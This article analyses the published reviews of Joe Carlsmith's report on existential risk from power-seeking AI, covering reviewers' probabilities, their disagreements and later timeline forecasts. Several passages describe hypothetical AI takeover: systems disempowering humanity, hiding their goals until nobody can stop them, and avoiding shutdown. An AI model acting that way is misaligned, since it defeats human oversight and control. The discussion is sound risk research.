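# The reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"

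## The report, the questionnaire and the reviewers

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, released a draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report argues that advanced AI systems might seek power in unintended ways and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get roughly a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy then asked outside readers to review the draft and give their own probabilities. In December 2021 Carlsmith published ten of the reviews, most with his replies, in a post titled *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Two more reviews followed. The twelve reviewers' estimates range from 0.00002% to above 77%.

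Open Philanthropy funds work on reducing such risks, so it had a practical interest in the answer. The report was part of its "Worldview Investigations" project. In the announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith stressed that the draft gave his own rough and unstable views, not the organisation's, and invited feedback.

### Which systems the argument concerns

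The worry starts from the idea that power, such as money, computing resources or the ability to stay switched on, usually helps an agent whatever its goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would therefore tend to seek power. Carlsmith contrasts the danger of such agents with ordinary technical failure. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people who wanted to stop it.

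Most software could never behave like this, so Carlsmith limits the argument to APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which must have all three properties.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. This is a weaker requirement than superintelligence, or than matching humans at everything, and a collection of smaller systems working together can meet it. "Today's world" means the world of 2021. Carlsmith explained this choice in a reply to the reviewer Ben Garfinkel, whose answers appear under the title *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He fixed the level deliberately, to allow for a future in which everyone's defences have also improved, so that APS systems exist but don't gain much power.

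Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, fits this definition, but a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't fit it either, unless it chooses its output to advance some objective.

Strategic awareness concerns how much of the world a system's model covers. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its planning. AlphaGo is not strategically aware, because its model covers only the Go board.

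Carlsmith included the second and third properties because instrumental convergence depends on them. A system can respond to a reason for seizing power only if it makes plans and understands how power would help it carry them out.

The premises also use the term "misaligned power-seeking", which means an AI's seeking to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. The last clause excludes plain incompetence. In a March 2022 talk at Harvard, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith compared an incompetent employee who gives a bad presentation with a misaligned one who steals the firm's money in some really smart way.

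A system is practically PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it actually receives; otherwise it is PS-misaligned. A system that would grab power in some situation therefore still meets the standard if that situation never arises. Developers could meet the standard by getting a system's objectives right across a very wide range of inputs or by tightly restricting the inputs it receives, and doing better at one reduces the need for the other.

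### The six premises and the 5%

Each premise is a claim about the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith estimated its probability assuming that all the earlier premises are true. The last column of the table gives the product of the probabilities up to and including each row.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
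| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Practically PS-aligned APS systems are much harder to build than PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
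| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calculates 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which he rounds to 5%. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The 40% for Disempowerment, for example, is his probability that AI will disempower humanity given a world that already has APS systems, strong reasons to build them, a serious alignment problem and a trillion dollars of damage, not his overall probability that it will happen.

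Carlsmith based the 65% for Timelines on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research. The report doesn't defend that forecast in detail. For Incentives, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for a great many tasks, but left a 20% chance that they won't be, for instance because collections of narrow, specialised systems do those tasks instead. He uses "incentives" in a slightly unusual sense. If people want tables and the only ones anyone can build are flammable, he would say there are incentives to build flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones.

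Alignment Difficulty was harder for him to estimate. He thought it would be very difficult to build an APS system that never seeks power under any circumstances. But the premise compares the difficulty of building a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually encounters with that of building one that misbehaves but is still tempting to use. Testing should expose many bad systems before release, and companies have reasons not to ship them. However, a system might hide its intentions, or its owners might knowingly take the risk because the profits are large or a rival is close behind. He gave the premise a probability of 40%.

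If all that holds, Carlsmith thought serious failures more likely than not. He had some doubt about this premise, High-Impact Failures, partly because he expected a good number of warning shots first, meaning contained AI failures damaging enough to alarm people. The premise therefore requires society to have responded to them inadequately. The systems might also be too limited in their abilities or time horizons to do so much damage, and the people deploying them would have strong reasons to avoid such a costly mistake. On Disempowerment, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humanity losing control of its future. Correction, meaning that society notices and stops misaligned systems before they disempower humanity, could still happen at that stage.

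For the final premise, Carlsmith followed the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so might a future in which people survive but have almost no say in what happens. He admitted that he hadn't thought about this premise very much.

The two premises at 40% lower the total the most. If both were certain and the other four stayed the same, the product would be about 32%.

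Carlsmith asked readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, such as someone releasing a dangerous system by accident. His most optimistic and most pessimistic values for the premises gave answers of about 0.1% and about 40%. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%.

### The questionnaire

All the reviewers except Nate Soares used the same form, which had twenty questions. The copy that Leopold Aschenbrenner returned in August 2021, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, began with general questions (does the project make sense, can you summarise the argument, what did you find unconvincing?) and then went through the report in order. Each part opened with a short summary of Carlsmith's reasoning. Reviewers said whether they found it persuasive, then gave a rough probability for the premise.

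Seven of the twenty questions called for a probability. Six covered the premises, one each, and the seventh covered existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios where all six premises are true. The seventh answer is the reviewer's overall estimate. The implied product is the six premise probabilities multiplied together, and the form did not require it to equal the overall estimate.

Reviewers were asked only for a "loose sense" of how likely each claim seemed, on the ground that even rough numbers are better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". A footnote gave a way to define such numbers using bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than if the event happens.

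Reviewers had plenty of room for objections and used it. Aschenbrenner wrote several pages before reaching the first question. Garfinkel restated the whole argument in his own terms and proposed a different definition of an APS system. Reviewers sent the form to one of Carlsmith's colleagues, to whom they could also send comments in confidence. Open Philanthropy planned to use the answers to improve the next version of the report. Carlsmith wrote his replies in the documents, beneath the points they answered, and marked them with his initials.

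This makes the disagreements unusually easy to follow, though Carlsmith usually has the last word. Some exchanges continued in the comments under the LessWrong post, where Carlsmith conceded to one reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, that he had misread a step in an argument about computing power, and said he would edit his reply.

A bigger limitation is that the reviewers could see Carlsmith's answers before giving their own. They had read the report, and the form listed all six of his probabilities just before asking for an overall estimate. This influenced Aschenbrenner, who kept Carlsmith's figure for three of the six premises and wrote of one, "I'll accept Joe's 40% here." When a reviewer's number matches Carlsmith's, it may reflect an independent judgement or just the lack of a strong reason to change it. Where reviewers differed from him, their answers are better evidence of what they thought.

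Soares set the form aside. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he wrote a free-form critique, with Carlsmith's replies inserted. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, added summaries of some of Soares's answers to those replies. For his probabilities Soares used a shorter version of the argument from the report's appendix, which has three premises:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
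2. Practically PS-aligned systems are much more difficult to build than PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
3. Deployed PS-misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe.

Soares gave no separate figures for Incentives, High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment or Catastrophe, because his version of the argument drops Incentives as a separate step and its third premise covers the other three. He also preferred his own idea of a dangerous system, one that can reason long and deeply enough to arrive at technologies like lethal nanomachines, and he granted that some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith might come from this difference.

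### Who the reviewers were

Four of the ten people whose reviews appeared in 2021 worked on AI risk or were moving into it. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation known for its pessimism about AI. Kokotajlo was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Garfinkel studied AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Neel Nanda was a Cambridge mathematics graduate starting a career in AI safety.

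Three of the reviewers were philosophers. Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studies how to do the most good with limited resources, and David Wallace was a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh. Aschenbrenner, a recent economics graduate of Columbia University, described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". The remaining two, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, chose to stay anonymous.

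One reader of the LessWrong post found this group surprising and asked why it had so few mainstream machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith answered that Open Philanthropy had approached a few reviewers because it wanted the best objections and expected them to have well-developed views that disagreed with the report, in either direction. It picked a few others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. A few more came after it told the Global Priorities Institute that it would welcome reviews from there, and the rest came by "miscellaneous routes". He said he would have liked more reviews from machine-learning researchers, but learning how that field in particular reacted "wasn't our priority here".

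He did not say which reviewers had come by which route. Still, given the account, the reviewers can't be treated as a sample of expert opinion. An organisation that looks for people at both ends of a debate will get a wide spread of answers, and the average will depend heavily on how many it invited from each end. The method is much better suited to collecting objections than to measuring what experts believe.

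Carlsmith posted the collection to the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site to LessWrong, on December 16, 2021, with the original ten reviews. On October 14, 2022, he added one by Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published it independently two weeks earlier, and on July 10, 2023, one by Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois. Aschenbrenner gave his answers nearly two years before Levinstein's review was added, and Carlsmith's own estimate at least doubled in that time, so the twelve sets of numbers reflect opinions from different times. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public. The last update, on October 18, 2023, linked to the results of a separate panel of 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, who had answered nearly the same questions.

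## The probabilities the reviewers gave

Carlsmith's post *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* lists the twelve reviewers' answers side by side. The table below orders them by overall estimate and includes Carlsmith's own. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall estimate |
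|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | none | 95% (assumes only Timelines) | 95% for the last three together | merged | merged | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
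| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% (unclear) | 50% | none | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (possible misreading) | <0.001% |
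| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares's row uses the three-premise version of the argument, so his figures after Timelines don't correspond to the other reviewers'. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called the resulting 77% a bit too low, partly because it leaves out catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. Lifland also allowed for such catastrophes, giving 30% for the six premises and roughly 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

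Wallace gave no number for Catastrophe. The five numbers he did give multiply to 1.7%, close to his overall 2%.

Anonymous 2's answers are the hardest to use. The Timelines figure could mean either more than 99% or more than 0.99%. The Catastrophe figure is stranger, because every other reviewer who answered that premise gave at least 50%. The premise assumes that disempowerment has happened, but Anonymous 2 may have estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe without that assumption.

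### How far apart the estimates are

Seven of the twelve overall estimates are below Carlsmith's 5% and five are above it. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest.

The median is about 2.75%. The mean is about 17%, or about 6% without Soares and Kokotajlo. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude and so gives tiny estimates far more influence, is about 1%. A one-number summary of the reviewers' answers could therefore reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 17%, depending on how they are averaged.

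The choice of reviewers affects the result about as much as the choice of average. Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2, the median more than doubles, to 6.25%. Without Soares and Kokotajlo, it is 2%. The median was also 2% for the ten reviews that Carlsmith published in December 2021. It rose only because Lifland and Levinstein, who joined later, both gave probabilities above 5%. The twelve reviewers are not a survey sample. Open Philanthropy invited some of them expecting disagreement, so the average partly reflects whom it invited.

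Some commenters on the LessWrong post mocked Thorstad's 0.00002%. One told the reviewers to do calibration training. Another replied that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, because anyone who spreads their belief over millions of possibilities must give some of them very low odds. This commenter still found some of the numbers "pretty ridiculous".

### Where the reviewers disagreed most

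The next table gives the range for each premise. It leaves out Soares after Timelines, because his later premises differ from the others'.

| Premise | Answers | Range | Median | Range without Thorstad and Anonymous 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 12 | 10% to >99% | 70% | 10–90% |
| Incentives | 11 | 20–90% | 80% | 50–90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 10 | 0.1–80% | 57.5% | 15–80% |
| High-Impact Failures | 11 | 10–95% | 65% | 10–95% |
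| Disempowerment | 11 | 0.5% or less to 95% | 50% | 20–95% |
| Catastrophe | 10 | far below 0.1% to 98% | 85% | 50–98% |

Because the argument multiplies the probabilities, it makes sense to compare these ranges as ratios. Raising one premise from 0.1% to 1% makes the total ten times larger, while raising it from 90% to 99% makes the total only a tenth larger. If we ignore Anonymous 2's doubtful answer on Catastrophe, the reviewers disagree most about Alignment Difficulty, where Anonymous 1's 80% is 800 times Thorstad's 0.1%. The range is also very wide for Disempowerment, where Kokotajlo's probability is 190 times Thorstad's.

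Thorstad gave the lowest answer in both comparisons, though. Without him and Anonymous 2, the widest ranges are on High-Impact Failures and Timelines, where the highest answer is nine or ten times the lowest. The range on High-Impact Failures is that wide only because Anonymous 1 gave 10%; the next lowest answer is Tarsney's 40%. On Timelines, Wallace (10%), Aschenbrenner (25%) and Garfinkel (30%) were all sceptical.

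The reviewers were closest on Incentives. Four of the eleven gave exactly Carlsmith's 80%, though they had seen his number first.

Multiplying the six medians gives about 9%, roughly three times the median overall estimate. One low answer is enough to pull down a reviewer's total, and the reviewers gave their low answers on different premises. Wallace's is on Timelines, Anonymous 1's is on High-Impact Failures, and Garfinkel's lowest is on Alignment Difficulty. They reached similarly small totals but disagreed about why the risk is small.

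### What separates each reviewer from Carlsmith

Dividing a reviewer's probability for a premise by Carlsmith's gives that premise's share of the gap between their implied products. Aschenbrenner's implied product is about 0.52%, a tenth of Carlsmith's 5.1%. He kept Carlsmith's numbers for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures, so the whole gap comes from the other three:

(25/65) × (20/40) × (50/95) ≈ 0.38 × 0.50 × 0.53 ≈ 0.10

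Timelines accounts for the largest share of the gap between Aschenbrenner's and Carlsmith's estimates, but less than half of it on a multiplicative scale. With Carlsmith's 65% for Timelines, Aschenbrenner's product would still be only about 1.4%.

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, or 8.5 times Carlsmith's total. Disempowerment accounts for a factor of 2.4 (95% against Carlsmith's 40%) and Alignment Difficulty for a factor of 1.9 (75% against 40%), which together make about 4.5. The other four premises account for the remaining factor of 1.9. Lifland's pattern is similar, except that Timelines contributes nothing because he gave the same 65% as Carlsmith. All four reviewers who answered all six premises and whose product was above 5% gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for both Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, and none was more than about a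 fifth higher on Timelines.

The reviewers below 5% show no such pattern. Anonymous 1 was more pessimistic than Carlsmith on Timelines, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, but their overall probability was only 2% because they gave High-Impact Failures 10%. With Carlsmith's 65% for that premise, the product would be about 15%, higher than Levinstein's. Garfinkel differed most from Carlsmith, in relative terms, on Alignment Difficulty (15% to Carlsmith's 40%), followed by Timelines (30% to 65%), and he was also a little lower on the last three premises.

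Thorstad's implied product is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Thorstad's probability is 400 times smaller than Carlsmith's for Alignment Difficulty and 80 times smaller for Disempowerment. If Thorstad had given Carlsmith's 40% for both, the product would be about 0.7%, which is not unusual in this group.

### The estimates if APS systems are feasible

A reviewer's overall estimate can be low because they think APS systems are fairly safe, or because they think these systems probably won't exist by 2070. Dividing the implied product by the Timelines probability separates the two reasons, because it gives the probability of catastrophe by 2070 given that it becomes feasible to build APS systems by then.

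| Reviewer | Implied product | Given Timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 77% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 57% |
| Lifland | 30% | 46% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 17% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 15% |
| Nanda | 9% | 14% |
| *Carlsmith* | *5.1%* | *7.9%* |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 0.41% | 1.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

Anonymous 2 is missing because there is no Alignment Difficulty figure for that reviewer. Wallace's figure is calculated with Catastrophe at 100%, and using Carlsmith's 95% instead would lower it only to 16%.

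Wallace's position changes the most when the estimates are conditional on APS systems. His overall estimate is less than half of Carlsmith's, but his conditional estimate is about twice Carlsmith's, and only Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland have higher ones. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner also had long timelines, but their conditional estimates are still between 1% and 2%, so convincing them that APS systems were coming would leave most of their disagreement with Carlsmith in place.

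These figures average over all the arrival dates up to 2070 that each reviewer thought possible, but some reviewers thought the danger depended on the date. Aschenbrenner called his longer timelines an important part of his optimism about alignment, because he expected people to have much more experience and better tools by the time APS systems arrived. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work) came after 2070. If someone had told Aschenbrenner in 2021 that APS systems would arrive in 2028, he would probably have given a figure higher than his 2%.

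### Kokotajlo and Carlsmith on timelines

One of the larger disagreements was about how soon APS systems would arrive, but the questionnaire covered only one date, 2070. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith gave similar probabilities for that date, 77% and 65%. However, Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030, and Carlsmith gave only about 20% by that year.

They argued about it in the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Kokotajlo's argument was about compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He argued that if you think twelve more orders of magnitude would be 80% likely to be enough to build APS systems with the ideas of 2020, you should give a good part of that 80%, perhaps half, to the first six. Otherwise you are claiming to tell apart two outlandish and very similar scenarios, one in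 which a huge increase in compute falls short and one in which an even larger increase is enough. He expected training compute to grow by five or six orders of magnitude in about a decade, because companies were rapidly spending more on training. That gives a high chance of APS systems by about 2030.

Carlsmith had at first misread this step. He accepted something close to it but rejected the starting point. He gave a 65% probability to twelve orders of magnitude being enough, which allowed him to put only about 25% on the first six.

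By the end they agreed that the trends in language models such as GPT-3 would probably continue for at least the next few orders of magnitude. They disagreed about whether this would produce APS systems or just superb text predictors that do very well on multiple-choice tests. Carlsmith quoted a recent paper reporting that scale helped Gopher, DeepMind's large language model, less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense than with other tasks. He added that other results on mathematics and logic were relevant.

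Kokotajlo thought the remaining gap hardly mattered, since a 20% probability by 2030 warrants much the same decisions as 50%. Carlsmith thought it did matter, especially for anyone who thinks the risk is much higher if APS systems come soon. He seems right, since many of the reviewers' later answers depended on how much time people would have to prepare.

### Expert timelines in late 2026

Since then many forecasters have moved towards Kokotajlo's view, including Aschenbrenner, who in 2021 thought Carlsmith's 65% by 2070 "seems too high". *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) recounts that by June 2024 Aschenbrenner was arguing in a book-length manuscript that AGI would arrive by 2027. He had earlier thought APS systems much less likely than powerful AI in general, so the two forecasts aren't about exactly the same thing, but the 25% is hard to reconcile with his later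 forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland now make forecasts together at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs. In April 2026 the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a forecast that was only slightly earlier. That month Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 would be "a bit of a long timeline" for superintelligence, by which he meant AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper.

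A much bigger change came in November. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect AI to be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

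Others changed their views in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

The evidence for these very short timelines is stronger for the automation of AI research than for the later step to superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then objected that they concern only the automation of AI research. Getting from there to AI that beats top experts in nearly every field may depend on slow outside processes, such as collecting data in those fields, and METR didn't study that step. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration. The first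 objection seems strong against a forecast of superintelligence in 2027, but much weaker against the Timelines premise, which allows until 2070 and doesn't require superiority in every field.

A large panel gives much later dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about AGI (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The panel's median date was 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article in Korean on how to score AGI forecasts. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel answered before METR's report appeared, and similar forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous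 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had also been too cautious. Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts that run for decades. Still, a median of 2050 for a system that broad already implies better than even odds by 2070.

None of these forecasts is about APS systems as Carlsmith defined them, and his definition makes the premise hard to score. An APS system needn't match humans at everything, so it could exist well before AGI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Claude Fable, a current Anthropic model, might already be better than the best humans at some types of tasks, though definitely not at everything. People can still reasonably disagree about whether those tasks bring enough power, and whether such a model plans with the strategic awareness Carlsmith had in mind.

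The three lowest answers on Timelines now look much too low. Raising them to 100% would change Wallace's total a great deal, but Garfinkel's by only about one percentage point. Even if all the reviewers treated Timelines as certain, their implied products would still range from 0.00003% to 90%.

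## The reviewers' arguments and Carlsmith's replies

Besides timelines, the reviewers disagreed about whether APS systems would seek power, whether people could stop the ones that did, and how bad it would be if nobody stopped them. Carlsmith conceded points in several of his replies.

### Would APS systems seek power?

Garfinkel found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. He accepted that for the vast majority of possible goals, the best plan would involve harmful grabs for power. But he doubted the stronger claim Carlsmith relied on, that an APS system whose objectives are flawed in any way will very probably seek power in some situation.

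His counterexample was an AI trained to avoid violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The trainers penalise anything close to violence, but the training environment has only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building it walks through fire exits but still hurts nobody, so it is misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith found the example useful. He said that objectives about achieving outcomes seem to give a system reasons to seek power, that objectives more like rules of conduct may not, and that he needed to be clearer about the difference.

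Garfinkel also described a toy car that can either leave its engine off or turn it on and choose among many speeds. Almost any goal would favour turning the engine on, because nearly all the car's possible futures start that way. But trainers who penalise the car for starting its engine will soon teach it to leave the engine off, and adding a thousand more speeds doesn't make the training harder. Garfinkel admitted that this is the simplest possible case, but it shows that the number of goals favouring an action can be a poor guide to how hard the action is to train away.

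He thought the word "objectives" made alignment sound harder than it might be. A couch potato makes plans and knows how the world works, but isn't a threat to anyone. Describing this person as a balance of many objectives, each pursued with full force, makes building a similar system sound like strapping thousands of rockets to an object and hoping it stays still. Carlsmith replied that couch potatoes do have objectives, such as eating snacks and avoiding hassle, and that most would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. They might seek more power if it were easy enough to get. He asked whether anyone could build a system that is just as harmless but also beats humans at science, strategy and hacking. He conceded that many people who are very good at science are like couch potatoes in other respects.

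Carlsmith and Garfinkel also disagreed about what human evolution suggests about AI. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want other things and often turn down chances to have more children. Carlsmith took this as evidence that training a system to do well by some standard needn't make it care about that standard. Garfinkel thought humans were a poor guide to power-seeking in AI, because violence often paid off in our evolutionary past. By high-end estimates he recalled, people who passed on their genes may have committed an average of 0.25 murders each. He argued that AI developers would almost never reward murder, and could often reward a system for letting someone switch it off.

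Carlsmith agreed that this might work and called it one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that a system trained not to kill people might find a loophole and freeze them instead. He also worried that developers can't penalise everything that looks like power-seeking, because they want systems to do some of it, such as learning useful information.

Garfinkel couldn't see how human feedback would turn a helpful assistant into a world conqueror, since people would have to reward worse and worse behaviour. Carlsmith answered that the behaviour might look good throughout. In his example, training first gives a science AI the goal of learning as much science as possible. Once the AI understands its situation, it may work out that it should behave well until nobody can stop it. Further training then rewards the good behaviour and leaves the goal in place. This is a good answer, but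 it makes much of the danger depend on one mechanism. Carlsmith called it "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

Garfinkel was more optimistic about modular systems, in which many separate AIs work together. Thousands of people and many pieces of software developed the International Space Station, and AI might do engineering in a similarly distributed way. The danger would then come from how the parts interact, and keeping humans involved at some of the connections between them could help a lot. Carlsmith agreed that a large organisation like Google isn't just a very big human, but he suspected that much of the important thinking would happen inside the modules, where people might not understand it.

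### What counts as planning?

In the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel and Carlsmith found that they meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel compared two versions of AlphaGo. One uses tree search, which looks ahead through sequences of moves before choosing one. The other has no search, and its neural network takes in the board and produces a move. With enough training, the second version could play as well as a human. Garfinkel said it still wouldn't be planning, because it doesn't simulate what might happen and its move won't improve if it has more time.

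Carlsmith called his own, looser notion "Joe-planning". A system does this if it runs something like simulations that help determine what it does. In principle, a neural network without explicit search could do this internally. "Ben-planning", his reading of Garfinkel, also requires the simulations to improve the system's overall policy, or how it turns situations into actions. He suggested testing for this by giving the system the same problem twice and seeing whether the simulations it ran the first time let it do better the second time.

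That test doesn't seem to capture what Garfinkel meant. AlphaGo with tree search would probably fail it, because it doesn't learn from one game to the next once it is in use, yet Garfinkel gave it as his example of a planner. A test of whether a system does better with more time to think is closer to his idea.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith also cared about planning for different reasons. Garfinkel thought it could hide dangerous changes. He gave the example of a Bond villain, who would get caught early if he had to learn world conquest by trial and error, the way people learn to ride a bike, but might not if he could rehearse it mentally. Carlsmith cared about planning's role in instrumental convergence, for which Joe-planning is enough. He granted that Ben-planning brings extra dangers, since the system can change its own behaviour without new data.

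Garfinkel wrote in his review that the best evidence that planning can emerge by itself would be models that do dramatically better with more time to think. Today's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do improve this much. Developers deliberately train them to reason at length, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that planning emerges by itself, but whether a network without search can plan now matters much less in practice.

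### Thorstad's case against instrumental convergence

According to Carlsmith's summary of the reviews, Thorstad, who gave Alignment Difficulty only 0.1%, wanted more of a positive argument for instrumental convergence. He developed the objection in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and then in a longer treatment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

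- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks the argument for AI risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but that its defenders mostly argue for the weaker claims. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. According to Carlsmith's summary, Levinstein's review makes the related point that humans aren't especially power-seeking.

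Thorstad argues that a misaligned system would be dangerous only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared so much about something else that this outweighed its concern about disempowerment. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but no threat to humanity. He doesn't think the known training failures show misalignment nearly severe enough to be dangerous. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but that was a very simple system. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

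The GPT-4o example is weak evidence. It shows that the model can produce a decent answer, but an AI that was hiding its goals would give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that a system aiming to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us.

Most of the paper is about a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power an agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

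Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power therefore measures how well an agent in that state could achieve, on average, the goals it might have. Turner and colleagues proved that if one state offers more options than another, it gives at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. An agent that has been shut down can only stay shut down, so under most shuffles the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

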